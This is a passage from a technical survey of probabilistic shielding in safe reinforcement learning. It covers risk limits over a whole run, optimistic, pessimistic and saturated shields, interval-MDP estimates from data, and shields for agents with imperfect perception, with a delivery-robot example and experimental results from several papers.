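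## Whether actions can be labelled once some risk is allowed

Moldovan and Abbeel argue in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* that no fixed list of safe states and actions can guarantee safety. They call a policy safe if the agent, recalled at a random moment, could still get home with a chosen probability. In their counterexample, two policies start with the same action a in the same state S, and both use another state, B. The first then alternates between actions a and b and is safe at a level of 0.8. The second repeats action c and ends up, with probability 1, in a state it can never leave. Labelling a in S "unsafe" would rule out the first policy, while labelling it "safe" would not guarantee safety. They conclude that safety depends on how often the agent visits a state, and therefore on the policy.

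A designer could exclude their second policy by forbidding c. The delivery robot shows the problem more clearly, because its safe and unsafe policies use exactly the same actions. With a risk limit of 0.001, the robot can afford two careful ledge trips:

| Ledge trips before it takes the detour forever | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005 | yes |
| 2 | 0.00099975 | yes |
| 3 | 0.00149925 | no |

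Labelling "ledge" unsafe at Depot rules out two acceptable trips, but labelling it safe lets the robot make any number of trips. The action would have to be labelled safe on the first two visits and unsafe from the third onward.

Counting visits is enough here, but in general the label depends on what the agent did earlier. Heck and colleagues give an example with three moves. On each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or a risky one that adds a 10 per cent chance of an error. The third move always carries a 10 per cent chance. The total risk is 10 per cent with no risky action, 19 per cent with one and 27.1 per cent with two. Under a limit of 20 per cent, the risky second move is therefore acceptable only if the first move was safe, although the agent is in the same state either way.

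### Risk the agent has already survived

Suppose the robot has made its two trips and is back at Depot, undamaged, next to a new robot of the same type. The limit lets the new robot take the ledge and stops the old one, although both would run the same risk for the same benefit. This seems unfair to the old robot's owner. The risk the old robot survived can't hurt anyone now, so counting it resembles the mistake of letting money already spent determine what to buy next. A limit fixed at the start also allows the robot only two trips in its life, whether it works for a week or ten years.

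These are reasons to renew the limit at every step. But the limit was meant to cover the whole run, which is a reason to fix it at the start. If the robot gets a new allowance whenever it returns to Depot, and uses it each time, it will eventually break. Making the robot plan ahead doesn't prevent this, because at every visit it can plan two more trips followed by detours, and after the first of them it can make the same plan again.

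The comparison with money already spent is also weaker than it looks. A fixed limit implies that three trips are too many, not that the third is more dangerous than the first. Someone who thinks the third trip is worth the risk should have set the limit at 0.0015.

The same disagreement appears in the theory of constrained MDPs. Under Bellman's principle, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every state it can reach. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (2011) describes a constrained MDP, constructed by Haviv in 1996, in which this principle fails. It also fails for the robot, because the original plan prescribes detours after the second trip, while a robot that starts from Depot with a full allowance should make two more trips. The 2011 paper restores a form of the principle by changing the constraint along the way to account for the slack the agent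 uses in getting from one state to the next. *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2015) derives a "risk-to-go" for the same purpose and uses it to solve Haviv's example with a plan that the agent has no reason to abandon later.

If an agent takes a risk and survives, there must be a rule for how much more risk it may take. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, study controllers that replan at every step. Such controllers usually limit the probability of a violation separately for each instant, so the total probability can grow with the length of the mission. Wang and Gros instead limit the probability of any violation during the whole mission, and require the remaining probability of safety to stay the same on average from one step to the next.

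For the robot, the plan to make two trips has a risk of 0.00099975. After the first trip, the remaining risk is 1 if the robot has broken and 0.0005 if it hasn't. The average remaining risk is 0.0005 × 1 + 0.9995 × 0.0005 = 0.00099975, the same as the original risk. Because this average includes the risk of 1 for a broken robot, a robot that survives must continue with a smaller risk allowance than it started with.

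The allowance can also grow after bad luck. At Skid, the robot's risk is at least 0.5, or 500 times the limit, but it has broken no rule, because the plan already included the small chance of a skid. For example, a robot might take the ledge once. If it doesn't skid, it takes the detour forever. If it skids and survives, it keeps taking the ledge until it breaks. The first trip breaks it with probability 0.0005, and it survives a skid with the same probability, so its total risk is exactly 0.001. This policy meets the limit, even though a robot that survives a skid is then certain to break.

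A designer who finds this unacceptable can also limit the risk that remains at later points, wherever the agent can still meet that second limit. Another compromise is to renew the original limit once a year. A limit of 0.001 a year allows a risk of about 3 per cent over 30 years, which the designer can at least calculate in advance.

Shields that apply the full risk limit again at every state mostly do so because it is easier than keeping track of past risk. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* ignores past risk for this reason, and it can let the agent reach states where no action meets the limit. In those states, it allows every action whose risk is within a fixed margin of the lowest available.

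### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

If the limit applies to the whole run, could a shield with a perfect memory enforce it without getting in the way of safe policies? Heck and colleagues prove that in general it could not. They state the two requirements as follows:

- *Strong safety*: whatever policy the agent has, the policy that results from the shield's corrections has a risk of at most ν.
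- *Strong permissiveness*: if the agent's policy already has a risk of at most ν, the shield never changes any of its choices.

Their shields can use the whole history of a run, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. Alshiekh and colleagues had shown that the classical shield meets both requirements for ν = 0.

The example that rules this out for higher limits has five states: a start, two rooms A and B, a goal and an error state. From the start, chance takes the agent to either room with probability 0.5. Each room has a careful action, which leads to the goal, and a reckless one, which leads to the error state. With a limit of 0.5, the policies without randomness have these risks:

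| In room A | In room B | Risk | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| careful | careful | 0 | yes |
| reckless | careful | 0.5 | yes |
| careful | reckless | 0.5 | yes |
| reckless | reckless | 1 | no |

Suppose some shield meets both requirements.

1. The second policy in the table is safe, so the shield must let the agent be reckless in A.
2. The third policy is safe, so the shield must let the agent be reckless in B.
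3. An agent in A has not been in B. What the shield has observed is therefore the same whether the agent would have been careful or reckless there, and likewise for an agent in B.
4. The shield therefore lets the fourth policy through unchanged. That policy has a risk of 1, which contradicts strong safety.

Heck and colleagues extend the proof to other limits by adding a chance move in front of the example. Changing the first move instead also works, and keeps the number of states at five. For any limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, let x be the smaller of ν/2 and (1 − ν)/2. The first move now takes the agent to each room with probability x, straight to the error state with probability ν − x, and straight to the goal otherwise. An agent that is reckless in one room has a risk of (ν − x) + x = ν, which is just acceptable. An agent that is reckless in both has a risk of ν + x, which is too high.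 The four steps then apply as before. They fail at ν = 0 because no safe policy is reckless in either room.

The proof holds however much memory or computation the shield has. Risk depends on what the agent might do in every possible run, and the shield observes only one run. A shield given the agent's whole policy in advance would avoid the problem, because it could calculate the total risk before the run began.

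The theorem guarantees only that some models have this conflict, but the delivery robot's model is one of them. If the robot survives its first ledge trip, it returns to Depot either having skidded or not. One safe policy makes a second ledge trip if the robot didn't skid and takes only detours if it did. The strange policy from above takes only detours if the robot didn't skid and takes the ledge forever if it did. Both policies have a risk of at most 0.001, so a fully permissive shield must allow both. But a robot that follows the riskier part of each, making a second ledge trip if it didn't skid and taking the ledge forever if it did, has a risk of about 0.0015.

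### The optimistic and the pessimistic shield

The shield can't observe the other branches, so it depends on an assumption about them. Heck and colleagues construct one shield using a best-case assumption and one using a worst-case assumption.

The optimistic shield adds up how much the agent's choices so far have raised the risk above the lowest achievable level. As before, r(s, a) is the risk of taking action a in state s if the agent makes the safest choices afterwards, and r(s) is the lowest such risk in that state. Then:

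incurred risk = sum of P(reaching this point) × (r(s, a) − r(s)), over all choices in the run so far

If the agent chooses at random, r(s, a) is the average over its possible actions. The probability of reaching a point accounts for both chance outcomes and the agent's random choices. The shield allows a choice if the incurred risk, including that choice, is at most ν − r(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it restricts the agent to actions that don't raise the lowest achievable risk.

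This shield never interferes with a safe policy. The sum of the same terms over every branch of the policy is at most the policy's total risk minus r(s₀). No term is negative, so the sum along a single run cannot exceed the sum over all branches. For a safe policy, the sum along any run therefore stays within the allowance.

The shield can still allow unsafe policies. Suppose that in the example with three moves, the agent tosses a coin for its first move and always takes the risky action on its second. The lowest achievable risk is 0.1 and the limit is 0.2, so the allowance is 0.1:

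| Part of the policy | Probability of reaching it | Risk added if the agent gets there | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 1 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Risky second move after a risky first | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.0405 |
| Risky second move after a safe first | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.045 |

A run that passes through the second row has an incurred risk of 0.0855, and one that passes through the third has 0.09. Both are below 0.1, so the shield allows every action. But the three contributions add up to 0.1305, and the policy's true risk is 0.2305.

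The optimistic shield blocks the delivery robot's third ledge trip if the robot didn't skid on the first two. If the robot skids on its first trip and survives, the shield lets it take the ledge forever. This happens to only one robot in 2,000, so each further trip adds almost nothing to the incurred risk. A robot that always tries to take the ledge has a total risk of about 0.0015 under this shield.

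The optimistic shield has a weaker guarantee, which is that the choices it allows on any single run are ones that some safe policy could have made. Heck and colleagues describe this as treating the policy as innocent until proven guilty.

The pessimistic shield instead assumes that the agent makes the most dangerous choices on every branch the shield doesn't observe. It adds up how much the agent's actual choices have reduced the risk from that worst case, and allows risky actions once this "incurred safety" is at least the difference between the highest possible risk and the limit. In the example with three moves, the difference is 0.271 − 0.2 = 0.071. The coin toss would add only 0.0405, so the shield blocks it and makes the agent take the safe action. That adds 0.081, so the agent may then take the risky action on its second move. Its final risk is 0.19.

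Every policy is safe under the pessimistic shield, and the shield blocks a choice only if the agent's choices so far are consistent with some unsafe policy. This condition often does little to limit blocking. The delivery robot can never gain any incurred safety, because after any number of detours it could still take the ledge every time from then on. The pessimistic shield therefore never lets it leave the depot by the ledge.

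With ν = 0, both shields reduce to the classical one. The δ-shield, which compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available, lacks even the weaker guarantees. Suppose δ is 0.5, the risk limit is 0.1, and an agent chooses once between two actions with risks of 0 and 0.1. Every policy is safe, but the shield blocks the second action. If the risks are 0.1 and 0.14, the shield allows the second action, although no safe policy could take it.

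### Shields that cannot be loosened

Safe shields that use all of the allowed risk fall between these two extremes. Heck and colleagues call a safe shield saturated if allowing any additional policy would make it unsafe.

The example with two rooms has infinitely many such shields. For any number p from 0 to 1, a shield can let the agent be reckless with probability at most p in A and at most 1 − p in B. The highest risk is then 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, exactly the limit. With p = 1, the agent can do as it likes in A and must be careful in B, and with p = 0 the reverse is true. None of these shields is more permissive than the others, so someone has to decide where the agent may take the risk. That decision is easy for the delivery robot, because nobody would give up an undamaged robot's second trip so that a robot that survived a skid could destroy itself.

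A saturated shield exists for every MDP, but the general proof uses the axiom of choice and gives no way to construct one. If the model has no cycles, a designer can compute one by linear programming. For other models, Heck and colleagues build shields step by step:

1. Start with the classical shield, which allows only actions that don't raise the lowest achievable risk.
2. Take a choice that the agent has made or wanted to make, together with the history that led to it, and provisionally allow it.
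3. Calculate the highest risk of any policy that the shield would now allow.
4. Keep the change if that risk is at most ν, and otherwise undo it. Then go on to the next choice.

Every shield in this sequence is safe and agrees with some saturated shield on the choices examined so far. The saturated shield that the sequence approaches depends on the order in which the choices are examined, because allowing a useless risk early can rule out a useful one later.

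An *offline* shield takes the choices from a log. An *online* shield starts without data and takes them from the agent's own episodes, so it blocks a risky choice the first time and may allow it from the next episode on. The online shield must not change during an episode. If it did, it could allow the agent to be reckless in whichever room, A or B, the agent happened to enter. The combined policy would then have a risk of 1, although each version of the shield was safe on its own.

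### Permissiveness in practice

Heck and colleagues compared these shields on four tasks: a slippery corridor with a pit, two drone deliveries, and a power-management problem in which a device must serve as many requests as possible before its battery runs out. On each task they tested a greedy agent that ignored safety, a timid one trained to prefer safe choices, and one that acted at random.

The greedy agent's results for power management, with a risk limit of 0.05, show the differences well:

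| Shield | Risk | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.479 | all |
| Classical | 0 | 77.1% |
| Multiplicative δ-shield | 0 | 77.1% |
| Additive δ-shield | 0.479 | about 100% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 76.7% |
| Optimistic | 0.161 | about 100% |
| Online | 0.047 | 83.9% |
| Offline | 0.050 | 84.8% |
| Offline, without memory | 0.044 | 84.4% |

The additive δ-shield had no effect on the risk, which stayed at almost ten times the limit. The multiplicative version behaved exactly like the classical shield, as it must when a risk of zero is achievable. Only the three constructed shields permitted some risk and kept it within the limit.

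The figures for the optimistic, pessimistic and online shields come from simulations, and those for power management probably understate the risk. Without a shield, the random agent had a risk of 0.131 on this task. With a limit of 0.2, the optimistic shield should never interfere with the agent, so the risk should stay the same, but the simulated risk was only 0.029. The simulated episodes lasted 50 steps, which may be too short for many of the failures to occur. This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the online shield's limit is proved and the offline shield's risk of 0.050 was calculated exactly.

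On other tasks the gain ranged from very large to nothing. In each cell below, the first number is the share of choices allowed and the second is the risk:

| Task and agent | Limit | Classical | Additive δ-shield | Online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, greedy | 0.1 | 2.0%, 0 | 2.0%, 0 | 20.4%, 0.100 |
| Smaller drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 20.7%, 0 | about 100%, 0.240 | 53.8%, 0.160 |
| Larger drone task, greedy | 0.2 | 16.0%, 0 | 91.5%, 0.139 | 73.3%, 0.197 |
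| Smaller drone task, random | 0.2 | 72.2%, 0 | 83.9%, 0.052 | 72.2%, 0 |

In the last two rows, the additive δ-shield stayed within the limit and allowed more than the online shield. A user couldn't have relied on this, since the same kind of shield broke the limit in the second row. Shields that use the full history are at a disadvantage in the last row, because a random agent seldom repeats a history exactly and permissions from earlier episodes rarely apply again. A constructed shield that used only the current state allowed 81.2 per cent of this agent's choices, with a risk of 0.027. But in the corridor with a limit of 0.1, the memoryless shield did no better than the classical one.

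The shields were fast. Even the slowest answered about 700 queries per second on a single processor core, and none needed more than 500 megabytes of additional memory. In most cases, the offline shields came close to their final permissiveness within about 40,000 steps. But the largest model had only 87,000 states, and longer episodes slowed the online shield considerably. The experiments also measured how many choices the shields allowed, which is different from how well the agents did their tasks, because 7 per cent more choices help an agent little if they are the wrong ones.

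### Labels on an enlarged state

The difficulties so far arise because the state doesn't include how much risk the agent may still take. *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) adds this information. Each state becomes a pair (s, q), where the "safety level" q is the highest risk allowed from that point on. A run starts with q = ν.

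When the agent acts, it also chooses a level q′ for every state that might come next. The shield allows the action if these levels meet two conditions:

sum of P(s′ | s, a) × q′(s′), over all next states s′, is at most q

q′(s′) ≥ r(s′) for every next state s′

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk than it has, and the second prevents it from setting a risk level that no policy could achieve. If the agent chooses among several actions at random, the first condition applies to the average across those actions.

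For the delivery robot, "ledge" requires a level of at least 0.0005, because the chance of a skid is 0.001 and Skid needs a level of at least 0.5. Suppose the robot always gives Skid this minimum and saves the rest for Ledge:

| Situation at Depot | Level q | May it take the ledge? |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.001 | yes |
| After one trip without a skid | 0.0005005 | yes |
| After two trips without a skid | 0.0000005 | only with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 |
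| After surviving a skid on the first trip | 0 | no |

"Ledge" again has a fixed label. It is safe at Depot if q is at least 0.0005 and unsafe otherwise, apart from the small random chance in the third row. The label depends on both the state and the level, so the same action at the same place can be safe for one robot and unsafe for another.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove by induction that every policy that depends only on the enlarged state keeps its risk at or below ν. The risk of an error within zero steps is at most the level q in any non-error state. If the risk of an error within n steps from every next state is at most that state's level, then the first condition keeps the risk within n + 1 steps at or below the current level. The bound holds for every n, so it also holds for the whole run.

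They also prove that the best policy in the enlarged model earns as much reward as the best safe policy in the original, if the lowest achievable risks are known exactly. Any safe policy can be translated into the enlarged model by setting each level to the policy's actual risk from that point on.

The enlarged model can allow every safe policy and no unsafe ones, which no ordinary shield can do, because the agent provides more information. In the example with two rooms, the agent must divide its allowance of 0.5 before it knows which room it will enter. It can give A a level of 1 and B a level of 0, or the reverse, or 0.5 to each. The shield can then judge actions in one room without making assumptions about what the agent would have done in the other. This requires an agent that learns to manage its allowance, whereas an ordinary shield has to work with any agent, including one that provides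 no information about its plans.

*ProSh*, a later paper with two of the same authors, gives an example of why the budget must be divided in advance rather than reduced as costs occur. The limit on expected cost is 0.5, and the best policy chooses between two actions with equal probability. A classical shield would block one of them. A method that subtracts costs as they occur would also reject the policy, because one of its possible runs costs more than 0.5, even though its expected cost doesn't.

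The guarantee requires a finite model. The designer must know every transition probability that affects safety and have an upper bound on the lowest achievable risk in each state. The usual iterative calculation starts from zero and approaches this risk from below, so stopping early would make states look safer than they are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use a method that also approaches it from above. With such bounds, the agent's reward gets as close as desired to the best possible, provided that some policy has a risk strictly below ν. Otherwise, even a tiny overestimate could make the task appear impossible.

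They tested the method on six simulated tasks, with limits from 0.001 to 0.05. In one, the agent fills a video buffer and may use the faster of two download speeds at most 20 times in 40 steps. In others, it crosses a bridge over lava, or it collects coins while a ghost chases it. The ghost's movements gave the coin task's model more than 100,000 states, even without the coins.

The shielded agent kept to the limit on every task, during and after training. On the bomb and bridge tasks, it earned nearly the highest possible reward. It usually learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield, and much more slowly on the bridge tasks, where an agent that ignores the lava can walk straight ahead. Two standard methods for constrained learning seemed to learn to keep to the limit, but neither earned a good reward on every task. When the researchers raised the limit to 0.5,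 one of these methods learned good policies on the two simplest tasks, though still more slowly than the shielded agent.

This comparison favours the shield, which had the true transition probabilities from the start, while the other methods had to learn from experience. "Safe during training" also means only that the risk in each episode stays within the limit. On the bridge tasks, training took 200,000 steps in episodes of at most 600 steps, so there were at least 333 episodes. With a limit of 0.01 for each, the guarantee could still allow three or more falls into the lava. Such falls do no damage in a simulation, but a designer who trains a physical robot would have to divide the limit among all the episodes.

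## Labels when the transition probabilities are estimated

In those tests, the shield had the true transition probabilities. The designer of a physical robot usually has to estimate them, and how much the designer needs to know depends on the labelling rule. The worst-case rule requires knowing only which transitions are possible. A probability threshold also requires knowing whether each transition's probability is above or below ε. A risk limit requires the probabilities themselves, or at least upper bounds on the resulting risks.

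The worst-case rule is therefore the least demanding for a designer who knows how the machine works, but in one way the most demanding for a designer who has only a record of past trips. A single skid proves that skids are possible, while no number of trips without a skid proves that they are impossible. Enough trips without a skid can show, with a chosen level of confidence, that the probability of a skid is below a threshold.

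### The cost of estimating a small probability

Suppose a designer wants to be 95 per cent confident that an action leads to some outcome with a probability below 0.001. If the probability were 0.001 or more, the chance of seeing n trials without the outcome would be at most 0.999^n. This falls to 0.05 when:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

The designer therefore needs 2,995 trials in which the outcome never occurs. The rule of three approximates the 95 per cent upper limit on an event's probability as 3/n after n trials without the event. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* takes the rule from a 1983 paper by Hanley and recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that a technique is safe because nothing has gone wrong yet.

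If the outcome occurs once during the test, the designer needs about 4,740 trials instead of 2,995. If the true probability is 0.0009, just below the threshold, it takes roughly 250,000 trials to confirm that it is below. Long runs require far smaller thresholds, such as 1 in 32 billion for an agent that acts once a second for a year. Testing one action against that threshold would take about 96 billion trials, or 3,000 years at one trial per second.

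Any trial may also cause the disaster. The test gives 95 per cent confidence only because an action above the threshold would probably have produced the outcome during the trials. If the outcome is fatal, running the full test on such an action therefore destroys the robot with a probability of at least 95 per cent. The delivery robot has slightly better odds on the ledge because it survives half of its skids, but its chance of completing 2,995 careful trips is still only 22 per cent.

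Knowledge from other sources can reduce the number of trials needed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend combining the data with other knowledge of the event. They also warn that cautious upper limits can lead to poor decisions later. Suppose the robot has got stuck on 1 per cent of 100,000 trips along one path, and has used another path 100 times without trouble. The upper limit on the chance of getting stuck on the second path is about 3 per cent, so a robot that chooses the path with the smaller upper limit will keep using the first, even if the second is perfectly safe.

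### Why the average model can mislead

A designer who can't run that many trials could plan with a best estimate instead, such as the average of the models that seem plausible. Moldovan and Abbeel give an example of a policy that is unsafe when two models are equally likely, although it is safe in the average of the two.

For example, suppose the robot's only way home is through a door that either always opens or is permanently locked, each with probability 0.5. In the average model, each push opens the door with probability 0.5, independently of the others, so a robot that keeps pushing gets home with probability 1. In reality, if the first push fails, all the others will too, so the robot gets home with probability only 0.5.

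In the other example, state B has a way back in both models, but through a different state in each. The agent can be certain that a way back exists and still not know which way to take, as at the fork with two untried paths. So the agent needs one policy that is safe enough across all plausible models, and checking that each model contains some safe policy isn't enough.

Moldovan and Abbeel keep the average model, because it is easy to plan with, but charge the agent for uncertainty. The charge for an action is:

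σ(s, a) = sum of E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p(s′ | s, a))], over all next states s′

P is the unknown true probability, p is its average, and E is the average over the plausible models. They prove that the average model with these charges never overstates the chance of getting home. For the door, the charge for each push is 0.5. The calculated value v of pushing until the door opens satisfies v = −0.5 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.5v, so v = 0. The true chance is 0.5, so the method is very cautious here. They found that half the charge would have been enough in their terrain experiments. For the door, half the charge would give exactly the true chance of 0.5.

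They tested the method on a simulated rover exploring an area of Mars 2 kilometres long and 1 kilometre wide. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater and never get out. The table shows how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps:

| Required chance of being able to return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
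|---|---|
| none | 3,214 |
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

Without a safety requirement, the rover soon got stuck in a crater, so even the most cautious version learned more than twice as much. When Moldovan and Abbeel applied the 0.98 requirement to the plain average model, the rover did as badly as with no requirement.

### Intervals in place of probabilities

An interval MDP gives each transition a range of probabilities, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, instead of a single number. It represents every MDP whose probabilities lie within these ranges and add up to one for each action.

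Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the ranges from counts. If the data contain N trials of an action, each range extends on either side of the estimated probability by:

η = √( ln(2/δ_T) / 2N )

δ_T is the accepted probability that the range for a single transition does not contain the true value. If the δ_T of all the transitions add up to δ, all the ranges are correct at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

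This formula is simple, but it requires more data than necessary when outcomes are rare. The delivery robot has six uncertain transitions, two each for "ledge", "hurry" and "brake". With δ = 0.1, the formula requires about 2.4 million trips to narrow the range for the probability of a skid to 0.001 on either side of the estimate. An exact calculation, like the one that gave 2,995 trials, would bring the upper limit down to 0.001 after only about 4,800 trips without a skid. Galesloot and colleagues acknowledge that other statistical methods can give narrower ranges.

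To find the highest risk that the ranges allow, the designer changes one of the earlier equations:

r(s, a) = max of [sum of P(s′ | s, a) × r(s′), over all next states s′], over all P within the ranges

r(s) is still the lowest r(s, a) among the available actions. The maximum is easy to find: give each outcome its lower limit, then hand out the remaining probability to the riskiest outcomes first, up to their upper limits.

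This is a worst case over models, whereas the worst-case rule uses the worst case over outcomes. Under the worst-case rule, an opponent chooses the next state, so any possible skid makes "ledge" unsafe. In an interval MDP, the opponent chooses only the probabilities, and the next state is then random. Suppose the estimated probability of a skid is between 0.0005 and 0.002, and the estimated probability that braking breaks the robot is between 0.4 and 0.6. The risk of one careful ledge trip is then between 0.0002 and 0.0012. With a risk limit of 0.001, "ledge" is also unsafe in the worst case over models, but more data could change that.

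With no data, the ranges run from almost 0 to 1, and the two worst cases nearly coincide. As data accumulate, the ranges shrink towards the true probabilities, and the highest risk approaches the true risk.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues discuss an action whose risk lies between 10 and 30 per cent, when the limit is 20 per cent. A robust shield uses the 30 per cent figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10 per cent figure and allows it. The optimistic shield lets the agent find out what the risk is, which makes sense in a simulation. If an error could hurt someone, only the robust shield is easy to defend.

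Both papers assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. Every possible transition therefore gets a lower limit slightly above zero, 10⁻⁸ in their experiments. A door that opens once in 100 million pushes still opens eventually, so an interval MDP with these limits can't represent a permanently locked door. As with classical shields, the guarantee also fails if the designer's list omits a possible transition, such as a skid.

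### A shield that improves during training

Brorholt and colleagues let the agent collect the data itself while it learns its task. Every 1,000 episodes, their program updates the ranges from everything the agent has experienced and computes a new shield. The shield allows an action if its highest risk over the next 100 steps is at most 5 per cent, assuming the agent makes the safest choices afterwards. If no action passes, the shield allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the safest action's.

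A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would relax it, because it treats an action known to be dangerous the same as one the agent has hardly tried. At each step, the agent therefore has a 5 per cent chance of picking at random from all the actions, including those the shield blocks. When the researchers limited these random choices to permitted actions, the agent stopped exploring once it had found one acceptable route, and in two of the five test environments it missed better ones.

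This makes the method hard to recommend for a machine that can break, because an agent that takes 100 steps per episode would take about five of them without protection.

The researchers repeated each experiment 100 times. The differences were greatest in two environments. In one, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a risk of slipping. In the other, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in:

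| Environment | Shield | Reward | Unsafe runs under the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossroads | none | 9.57 | 40.1% |
| Crossroads | adaptive | 5.12 | 0.0% |
| Gravity well | none | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Gravity well | adaptive | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Gravity well | computed from the true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The unshielded agents learned unsafe policies despite a large penalty for errors. At the gravity well, the adaptive shield was about as safe as a shield with the true probabilities, but the agent received less than half as much reward because the adaptive shield had to estimate those probabilities.

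In the other three environments, between 3.6 and 8.3 per cent of runs with the adaptive shield were unsafe. The rate can exceed 5 per cent because the limit applies to each action separately and the shield has a fallback. The highest rate was in a task where an aircraft must avoid another plane that changes altitude at random. The shield used its fallback most of the time in that task, because learning the other plane's behaviour takes a lot of data.

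Robust estimates didn't always lead to safer policies. In the aircraft task, the agent first found an imperfect route and used it often, so the ranges along that route became narrow. Other routes had wide ranges and therefore looked riskier, so the shield kept the agent on the imperfect route. Winkler and colleagues warn about this problem with cautious upper limits.

The results depended heavily on the settings. At the crossroads, where the roads are 100 steps long, a shield with a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer allowed the risky road, and 40.1 per cent of runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield. Updating the shield more often didn't reliably help. In an environment where an ant must get past a predator, updating every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 lowered the reward from 5.27 to −10.74 and raised the share of unsafe runs from 4.5 to 9.7 per cent, probably because each new shield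 changes what the agent can do, so its policy has to adapt again.

### A shield from a fixed dataset

Galesloot and colleagues avoid the danger of exploring by using existing data. Their method starts with a record of an earlier policy's behaviour, a list of unsafe states and a list of target states. It builds an interval MDP from the record and allows an action only if, even in the worst model, the agent can still have a probability above 1 − θ of reaching a target without entering an unsafe state.

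They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every action the shield allows also meets this standard in the true process, provided that every state has an action that meets it. Like other limits on single actions, this standard doesn't limit the risk of a whole run.

They combined the shield with two existing methods for improving a policy from recorded data. One of them keeps the old policy wherever the data are too sparse to justify a change, which is safe only if the old policy was safe. The shielded version first removes from the old policy the actions that the shield blocks.

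The researchers ran each experiment 1,000 times on four tasks, with δ = 0.1. The shield helped most with small datasets, and with large ones the shielded and unshielded methods performed about equally well. On the largest task, a version of Pac-Man with two ghosts and 118,000 states, the average result of the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs was better than the average of all unshielded runs, whatever the size of the dataset. On a frozen lake with holes, the shielded agent almost never learned an unsafe policy, but with little data it avoided the holes and never reached the goal.

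The limit θ is hard to choose. In some tasks, for example, the old policy with the shield applied got worse as the dataset grew. More data narrowed the ranges and lowered the worst-case risks, so more actions passed the same limit, including some fairly risky ones. The researchers had chosen θ (0.2 in three of the tasks) to work well with small datasets, where a strict limit would have blocked nearly every action. A limit chosen this way partly compensates for missing data, so it no longer represents the acceptable level of risk.

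The datasets were also unusually informative about danger, because the policies that produced them chose actions at random half of the time, and 95 per cent of the time in one task. The logs of a careful human operator would contain few risky actions, so the ranges for those actions would stay wide and the shield would keep blocking them. That is sensible, but the new policy could not differ much from what the operator already did.

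*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) also uses a learned set of models, but its shield restricts the agent to policies that are safe as a whole instead of judging each action separately. With high confidence, the agent is safe during and after learning, and its reward approaches the best possible as the learned set gets more accurate. In the experiments, shields that used single estimates of the transition probabilities instead of ranges could violate the safety requirement.

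### When the agent is unsure of its state

All these methods assume that the agent knows which state it is in. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) studies an aircraft that has to follow the centreline of a taxiway using a camera. A neural network estimates the aircraft's position and heading, sometimes wrongly, and the model divides these into 15 states.

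The shield uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a single estimate of the state into a set of possible states. The designer chooses a confidence level, such as 95 per cent, and uses labelled images to find how large the sets must be to contain the true state that often. The shield then allows an action only if it is safe in every state in the set. This applies the worst-case rule to the states the aircraft might be in now, instead of those it might enter next.

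The researchers used 5,500 images from a simulated robot in place of an aircraft, and tested confidence levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent. Higher levels led to fewer failures but larger sets of states, and a larger set is less likely to have an action that is safe in all of its states. When no such action existed, the aircraft counted as stuck. It completed more runs at 95 per cent than with a shield that relied on the network's single estimate, but fewer at the higher levels because it got stuck so often.

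Even with perfect perception, the guarantee is weak over many steps. If the shield allows only actions with a risk of at most λ and the aircraft never gets stuck, Scarbro and colleagues prove that the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)^n. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, this bound is 96 per cent. They leave a guarantee for imperfect perception to future work. Such a guarantee is difficult because conformal prediction is reliable only for images like those in the labelled set. They took these images at random positions, but an aircraft under a shield visits some positions far more often than others.

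*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) avoids this problem by estimating how often each true state produces each reading. These probabilities don't depend on where the aircraft goes. The shield uses a range for each probability and computes every belief about the current state that fits the readings so far.

In their example, there are two states, and an action is safe only in state 1. Before the next reading, the probability of state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The reading that follows has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the probability of state 1 is now:

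(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 7/13 ≈ 0.54

In the best case it is 27/31, or about 0.87. A shield that requires a probability of at least 0.5 that the action is safe allows the action, and a shield that requires 0.6 blocks it.

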